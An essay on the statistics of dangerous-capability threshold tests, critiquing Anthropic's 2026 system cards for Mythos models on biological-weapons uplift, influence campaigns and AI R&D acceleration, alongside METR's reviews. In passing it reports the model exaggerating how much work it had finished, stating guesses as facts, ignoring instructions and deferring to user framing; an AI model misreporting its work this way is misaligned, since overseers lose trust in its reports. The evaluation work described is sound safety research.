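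The slopes show which benchmarks are sharp. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty of about 145 on the index. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI would therefore be a much better test for a threshold near 145, though WeirdML would remain useful over a wider range. A benchmark with a shallow slope is good for tracking progress over several years, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

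A linked scale depends on several assumptions:

- **One ability explains the scores.** Ho and colleagues know that this is only roughly true. Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. A model could therefore reach a given index value through coding skill while remaining weak in virology.
- **Enough models took several of the tests.** Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.
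- **The tests were sound.** The fitted curve interprets failures caused by wrong answer keys as difficulty.
- **Testers used comparable conditions.** Some of the scores come from outside sources that gave different models different scaffolding.

The scale is least certain at the top. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. An overestimate would make the first model to succeed on one look more capable than it is.

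Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model except the two anchor models, which have none because they define the scale. The other models' intervals therefore show uncertainty relative to those two.

A general index can give early warning that a model is much stronger than its predecessor and needs a full set of tests. A linked scale could help decide whether the model has crossed the threshold only if all its tests measured the dangerous ability. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and a developer could build one for virology if enough models had taken enough virology tests.

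### Keeping the test sharp

A developer that expects to test many models should keep an item bank, a stock of items larger than any one test. For each item, the developer should record the topic, the estimated difficulty and its standard error, the result of the last audit, and every time a model was given the item. For each test, the developer then draws a fresh selection with the same mix of topics and difficulties.

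An adaptive test keeps choosing the same few excellent items from its bank, so those items wear out sooner than the rest. Exam boards limit how often an item can appear, a practice called exposure control, and *S2A3* (2026) proposes a method for high-stakes adaptive tests that adds some randomness to the selection. Exposure matters to AI developers because test logs can end up in training data, or engineers may tune a model after seeing its mistakes.

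A developer can check for leaks by keeping a reserve of items that no model has seen. Suppose a new model gets 75 of 100 old items right and 60 of 100 reserve items of the same estimated difficulty. The gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The developer should base its verdict on the reserve items and investigate the old ones. It also has to write new reserve items, because a model has now seen these.

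Developers should retire items that have leaked, items whose keys experts can't settle, and items that no longer match the wording of the threshold. They have less reason to retire an item because every frontier model passes it. If the item is at the capability threshold, those passes still show that the models are above it. Akhtar and colleagues suggest criteria for retiring or revising benchmarks that no longer separate the top models, but those criteria suit leaderboards better than threshold tests. Developers need new items for the next threshold, and should keep the old ones for testing smaller models and models with some abilities deliberately removed.

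Any change to the items can change where the cut score should be. Suppose a developer replaces 20 of 100 threshold items with items two units harder, which a model at the threshold gets right only 12% of the time. Its expected score falls from 50% to about 42%. If the developer keeps the cut score at 50%, a model that has just reached the threshold will usually appear to be below it. Ling and colleagues make the general point that a repaired benchmark needs to be validated as a new one. The developer has to retest the reference models and specialists, as after an audit that changes questions, and should also recalculate the test's information at the new cut score.

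### Whether sharp items still stand for the danger

Choosing items for their statistics could gradually change what the test measures. Obscure questions about virus taxonomy might separate strong models from weak ones well, while a question about keeping a cell culture sterile might separate them poorly because it draws on practical knowledge that general ability doesn't predict. A program that keeps the most discriminating items would then keep the taxonomy questions and drop the one about sterile technique, even though sterile technique matters more in laboratory work.

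Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that, although their short tests reproduce the scores of the full benchmarks, this does not show that the benchmarks predict how safely a model behaves in use. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and built smaller tests that agreed better with human preferences. This is evidence that selecting items can bring a test closer to an outside standard, but people's preferences among chatbots are very different from the ability to cause harm.

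The design steps reduce the risk by fixing the topics before anyone looks at the statistics. The developer then selects items by difficulty only within each topic, and never drops a topic because its items discriminate poorly. If this rule leaves every item one unit from the ideal difficulty, the test needs about 27% more items for the same precision.

A developer can also check its items against more realistic tasks. Zheng and colleagues compared ability estimates from their adaptive multiple-choice test with the scores of 34 of the models on open-ended medical questions drawn from health records, and found a correlation of about 0.83. But the models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest of 2025, and almost any medical test would put such a varied group in roughly the right order. For a trigger decision, the developer needs to know whether the agreement holds among models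 close to the threshold, and it may have only a few of those to compare.

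## Published threshold decisions and what their tests could resolve

Developers of frontier models usually publish a system card with each release, describing how they tested the model and what they concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives figures for most of its tests and identifies those Anthropic no longer trusts. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone. The two differ only in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic relaxes for vetted Mythos users.

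### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

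In the summary of the card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but doesn't make clear that this judgment is a precaution. Further on, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that the test results support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross it. It adds that, to be conservative, it has treated earlier models as having crossed the threshold.

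Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold. It still kept the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5.

The CB-1 safeguards would therefore stay in place regardless of the new test results, so the tests' resolution mattered only for the CB-2 verdict.

### The tests for known weapons

Three automated tests are relevant to CB-1. For each, Anthropic sets a score above which it calls a result notable. This is weaker than a cut score because exceeding it does not determine any decision by itself.

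Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where the bar was 0.80. If these tasks stand for all the similar tasks that specialists might have written, Anthropic has a sample of two. The average is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.03. But two values give such a poor estimate of how much tasks vary that the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7, which puts the lower end of the interval at 0.46. If only these two tasks matter, 0.81 is still so close to the bar that a rerun could easily score below it.

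The second test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, because even if the test had only 50 questions, the interval around the model's score would run from about 0.44 to 0.72, well above the expert average.

The same test can't rank recent models. Anthropic had rewritten the software that runs it, so that it would support newer models' settings for thinking and effort, and it published scores for two earlier models under both versions:

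| Model | Old implementation | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 was ahead on the old version of the software and behind on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is consistent with the standard error of about 3 percentage points for a score near 0.57 on a 300-question test. Software changes can also distort comparisons across system cards. If Anthropic had run only the new model on the new software and copied the old scores from earlier cards, part of any apparent trend would have come from the software.

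The third test concerns the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on customers' orders. It covers ten pathogens, with five grading criteria for each. To reach Anthropic's lower level of concern, a model must meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 did so for one pathogen.

One success in ten gives an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%, which is clearly short of mastery. But ten out of ten is a poor pass mark, because a model that succeeded on 90% of such targets would miss it nearly two times in three. A perfect model with one try per pathogen would miss it just as often if the grader wrongly rejected 10% of valid answers. Anthropic warns that the scoring may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test.

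### The tests for new weapons

Anthropic uses two automated tests for CB-2, both built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics from unpublished data, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

In the first, participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but aren't told what the score measures. They predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that should score high. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one bar at the 75th percentile of their results and another at the best result.

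Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its average score passed the lower bar on design and the 90th percentile on prediction. One of its prediction attempts scored higher than the best person.

The bars are uncertain. With 57 people, the sample's 75th-percentile score could fall anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population. Comparing a model's best attempt with the best person also favors the model, because the model had eight tries. A participant of typical skill who tried eight times would beat all 57 people about 12% of the time.

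Eight attempts at one task narrow the uncertainty about how well Mythos 5.1 does on this dataset, but not about how well it would do on another.

Anthropic used to report the accuracy of all the predictions and the score of the best design. Since Mythos 5 it has also reported the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the score of the median design, because these separate recent models better. Adding them is reasonable when a test is losing its ability to tell models apart. However, a developer that picks a measure because it shows differences will sometimes pick one that showed them by chance. Anthropic set no bars for the new measures and still uses the old ones for its formal comparison. This avoids moving the bar, but it means the measures that separate recent models better don't affect the verdict.

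The model may also have been capable of more than the test showed. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which outside reviewers valued at about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources. Anthropic ran a second version of the task with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the budget and the reports changed together, the results don't show how much a larger budget alone would have helped.

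The second test asked for predictions about a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos 5.1 had to beat a standard protein model, and it did so by reasoning alone. The test has no human baseline. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two of the five test conditions, but Anthropic read the models' reasoning and did not take this as a loss of relevant ability.

Mythos 5.1 passed a bar on both tests for CB-2, and Anthropic still placed it below the threshold. These results are consistent because Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators of skills that are necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. A clear failure would have helped to rule CB-2 out, but after a pass, people had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

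### What small panels can show

Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate how much it added, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, and a third expert gave it 0.

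Ratings of 3, 3 and 0 average 2, with a 95% interval that covers the whole scale. The three experts may have disagreed because they asked for different things, but three ratings are too few to show this.

Anthropic gives more weight to the fact that no expert has yet rated any model at 4, the top mark. If nine experts took part and none gave a 4, as many as 28% of similar experts might still have given one. A minority of such ratings would matter for a threshold about replacing a few exceptional people.

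A separate exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The biologist was an expert in plant disease on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. If the teams with general microbiologists did as well as those with plant disease experts, that would suggest the model had supplied the missing expertise.

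The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the generalists had closed most of the gap in this scenario, with specialists keeping a modest advantage.

Five teams were too few to show whether the specialists still had an edge. Two teams can be picked from five in ten ways, so even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. The exercise was almost certain not to find a clear difference, so the lack of one shouldn't reassure anyone in either direction. The specialists were also not the world-leading figures in the definition of CB-2, so matching them would not have proved that the model had crossed the threshold.

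The rest of the case is qualitative. Reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas, went along with whatever framing the user supplied, sometimes misreported the conclusions of earlier studies, and presented guesses as firm figures. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading scientist. But most of the experts worked with an earlier version that lacked the usual training to refuse. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and writes that this modestly lowers its confidence.

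One outside review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. It objected that the verdict relied so heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and that no third party had checked the biology findings before release, although one had examined the model's research abilities. Both objections are fair. More experts would narrow the intervals above. An independent assessor with access to the full ratings could also report whether the experts' written comments support the verdict, which matters more with so few experts.

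Another weakness is that Anthropic's argument relies partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did not significantly improve on the faults that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, but in June it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Even a small improvement would make the verdict on Mythos 5.1 less certain still. If Anthropic compares each new model mainly with the last one, several small improvements could carry a model across the threshold without any card recording a crossing.

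Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the new system card, reports that Anthropic ran a larger exercise for this version. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

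The larger panel helps because the exact interval for 13 out of 16 runs from 54% to 96%, so a majority of similar participants would probably have given the same answer. These answers are still the participants' opinions about what they could have done otherwise. There is also evidence pointing the other way, since no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz accepts that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without a cut score, nobody can calculate the test's resolution, which depends on the distance to that score. Without one, Anthropic could also find 3 out of 10 reassuring this year and 5 out of 10 next year.

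### A saturated test of influence campaigns

Anthropic also tests whether a model can run a deceptive influence campaign on social media. Its framework for meeting legal requirements has two tiers for this risk. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over time.

The test uses simulated social media platforms and two scenarios. The model tries each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty, and Anthropic reports the median score out of 32:

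| Model (without training to refuse) | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the scores were near the highest the simulation could measure, so the test no longer separated levels of ability close to the threshold. Second, Claude models simulated the targets, and fooling them may not be the same as persuading people.

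The second reason is the stronger one. A score near the ceiling is evidence that the model has reached the level the test covers, although it is a poor basis for an upper limit on the model's ability. If the simulation faithfully copied the real task, saturation would count in favor of "above". Saturation leaves the question open here because nobody knows how simulated success relates to real success, and harder simulated scenarios would not settle that.

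Anthropic also handled this result differently from CB-1, though in both cases it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. For CB-1 it applied the safeguards as though the model had. For Tier 2 it wrote that the model had not conclusively passed, and that it would keep improving its safeguards while it built a more realistic test. In effect, the burden of proof is to show that a model is below CB-1 but above Tier 2. There may be good reasons for this, such as the smaller scale of the harm or the public version's refusal of both scenarios. A developer should state those reasons before the test, because the burden of proof decides the outcome when the test is inconclusive.

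### An index with a wide interval

For automated AI research, Anthropic follows its models' progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the linked scale that combines many benchmarks into one number. In September it published these estimates:

| Model | Index | 95% interval | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
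| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

(The last column is presumably the number of benchmark results for each model.)

The two decimal places suggest far more precision than the interval allows. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is 10.8 points wide, while the model's lead over Opus 5 is 1.25 points. The interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, as one would expect when few benchmarks are hard enough for the model.

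This width of 10.8 points equals roughly nine months of progress, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on its public index rises by about 14 points a year. That figure is only a rough guide, because a point on Anthropic's scale may not be the same size as a point on Epoch's. Both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Epoch's has a second anchor that fixes the size of a point, and Anthropic does not mention that anchor. Anthropic also warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because they come from internal benchmark results.

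The interval may also be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the refits vary less than estimates from entirely new sets would. For a simple average of independent results, the relation is:

spread of the refits = SE × √( (1 − 0.8) / 0.8 ) = 0.5 × SE

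An interval that treated the benchmarks as a sample of all similar benchmarks would then be about twice as wide, or roughly 22 points for Mythos 5.1. The factor of two is approximate because the index is not a simple average. The ends of the published interval are also imprecise, since each depends on the two or three most extreme refits out of 100.

The difference between two models may be more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. Mythos 5 had more than twice as many results as Mythos 5.1, yet its interval is only 15% narrower. So much of the uncertainty probably comes from the scale, for example from how hard the top benchmarks are, and would move all the models' scores up or down together. Anthropic could check this by calculating the difference between two models in each refit and publishing an interval for that difference.

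None of this settles whether the model has crossed the threshold, because no index value corresponds to automated AI research. Anthropic uses the index to see whether progress is speeding up, which depends more on the slope of the line through many models than on any one model's score.

### What replaced the tests of AI research

Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. For the second condition, it looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

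Anthropic used to rely partly on automated research tasks. Recent models beat the best human results on many of these tasks, so Anthropic did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1 and used four other kinds of evidence instead.

The most important evidence is the experience of Anthropic's own staff, who used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much it had finished, and ignored key instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its staff, especially the more senior ones.

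Staff experience has no item count or standard error, and it comes from people whose employer wants to release the model. But it concerns the actual job, which no benchmark does. A coarse measurement is also enough when the model is far from the threshold, as it would be if dozens of researchers all found that it couldn't do their work unaided.

The same people are less reliable at estimating numbers. In April, Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview had raised their productivity compared with no AI. Their average answer was about fourfold, while Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR, which examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects the staff's figures were too high.

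Anthropic also built a test called CoBench from real problems that its engineers had solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a fault. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

This is a sensible design for ruling a capability out, since a model that can't diagnose such faults can't do the whole job. Its weak point is the answer key. Another model grades each answer against the cause that engineers identified at the time. If those records or the grader were wrong on 15% of the problems, even a perfect model would average only about 85%, and the test could no longer rule anything out. The rest of the evidence does not suggest that Mythos 5.1 is near that point, but Anthropic would need to audit the key before relying on the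 85% line for a stronger model. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, although staff found it somewhat less useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the newer model may investigate more briefly on the same budget, in which case the result would partly reflect elicitation.

The third replacement was outside testing by METR, which had ten business days. It used the scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and it ran three tasks of its own. Mythos 5.1 did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it got constant numerical feedback, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also said that it had not set out to verify compliance with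 any threshold.

The fourth was a set of internal measures of the pace of research, most of which Anthropic withheld from the public. These measures bear on the second condition, where the result was much closer to the threshold.

### A measured pace close to a factor of two

According to a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index already showed progress speeding up in April, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where the analyst placed the change in slope. That range includes values below and above the factor of two. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, so it did not count toward the threshold. By September, Anthropic interpreted the data as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

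Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models that existed on July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

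In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR was right. A company that measures 1.97, with an error far larger than the 0.03 separating it from the threshold, has an undetermined result. If the company publishes that result as "not yet", readers can't tell that it was undetermined without the private figures.

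The same day, November 5, METR published a second and larger study of Anthropic. Its staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
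| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main interval contains 2, so the verdict on whether the pace has doubled is "undetermined". More data would narrow the interval only slowly. If the true factor is 1.9, the interval would have to be about six times narrower to exclude 2. The choice of method matters more than the sampling error, and the choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump, while the unreleased ones show continuing acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI helping to build its successors.) Outside tests such as those by Kinniment and colleagues cover public models, so they can't settle whether the acceleration is continuing.

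METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The threshold also requires that the acceleration come from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it but calls this very uncertain. Counting only 80% of the increase lowers the estimated factor from 1.9 to about 1.7, and its interval from 1.5 to 2.8 down to about 1.4 to 2.4. The adjusted interval still contains 2, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about the 80%.

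Experts drew opposite conclusions from this evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. A few days later, in the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that it had not been crossed. Mowshowitz objects strongly to that decision, though he thinks most such judgments turn out well.

The public can't judge between them because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is itself a safety concern. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement. But it would have shown outsiders whether the dispute was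 about the measurements or about the meaning of "dramatic". An estimate of 1.9 is below a strict threshold of 2, but it is hard not to call it dramatic.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

When tests have not resolved whether a model has crossed a threshold, the most cautious response developers have taken is to apply the safeguards as though it had. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its third level of protections for Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model required them, and it still does so for CB-1. OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity.

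This approach errs in the less dangerous direction and gives the developer a reason to pay for more precise tests. It can also be affordable. Anthropic reports that its 2025 protections were feasible at a reasonable cost.

Some of the burden of precaution falls on others, since expanded biology safeguards restrict legitimate research as well as misuse. A company that acts as a precaution also persuades few outsiders. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to convince governments and competitors to act, but a company that is unsure whether its model has crossed one has a weak case for asking them to accept the same restrictions.

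Developers can have less incentive to measure a capability once safeguards are in place. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections already exist. That saves effort on CB-1, but nobody may learn how far past the threshold the newest models are. OpenAI handled Astra in a better order, taking the precaution first to allow time for the harder tests.

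### Relying on judgment

Anthropic weighed all the evidence to decide whether the CB-2 and automated AI research thresholds had been crossed. Judgment can take into account facts that test scores don't reflect, such as a model's habit of reassuring users about obstacles that turn out to be real. When every quick test is saturated, a developer that refused to use judgment would have to treat every threshold as crossed.

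However, nobody knows how often such verdicts are wrong. Evaluators can calculate the chance that a 100-item test will clear a model that has reached the cut score, but not the chance that people in a meeting will do so after considering expert ratings, staff impressions and redacted indicators. Those people also usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

Developers can reduce the problem without giving up judgment. They can write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds, as Anthropic did with its 85% line for CoBench. They can collect each expert's verdict separately before any discussion, to record how much the experts disagree. They can also give an outside assessor the evidence they can't publish. METR's reviews are the best example so far, because METR could disclose both that it disagreed and that some of its reasons had been redacted. In May, METR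 (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic chose a third course in February 2026, when it replaced its policy. It had found its preset capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but given the state of evaluation science, Anthropic could not determine whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

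Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that one company might be unable to provide alone. It pointed to a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable states, which described the highest standard of security as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, an unresolved test at a higher level could therefore have required Anthropic to provide safeguards that it could not.

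The company moved its more ambitious goals into a published roadmap. These goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its own progress on them. It argues that defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply would have defeated the purpose. It also began publishing the risk reports that METR later reviewed, and the new policy requires outside review in some circumstances.

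A good argument for this is that a promise a company can't keep protects nobody, and that a report on the whole risk can use evidence that a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" would leave out. For example, METR's November review questioned Anthropic's August verdict on a threshold but agreed that the risk was low.

One objection is that the company changed its conditional promise just as it was becoming hard to rule out that the condition had been met. An if-then commitment restrains a developer only if the developer keeps it when doing so becomes burdensome. Rewriting the thresholds also makes it harder to compare verdicts over time. The August risk report opens by describing changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, the same two on which the company's later verdicts have been least certain. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows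 it to raise an alert threshold after a model has reached that threshold.

### Adding levels in between

In practice, Anthropic already doesn't tie its safeguards to a single threshold. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more biology safeguards than CB-1 required while maintaining that neither had reached CB-2. It also added protections against cyberattacks, although it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for that risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formalizing such steps as a series of warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, so that outsiders could see why safeguards had changed even though the model hadn't crossed a threshold.

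Intermediate levels, like Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, would make each error less serious but would require more precise tests. Halving the distance between two levels halves the margin, which quadruples the number of items needed to tell them apart at the same error rates. If a panel of nine experts can't tell whether a model is above or below CB-2, it won't be able to place the model reliably among four levels leading up to CB-2. The levels would work better if the developer accepted higher error rates at each one and tied each level to results it can measure cheaply, such as the feasibility scores from the November exercise.
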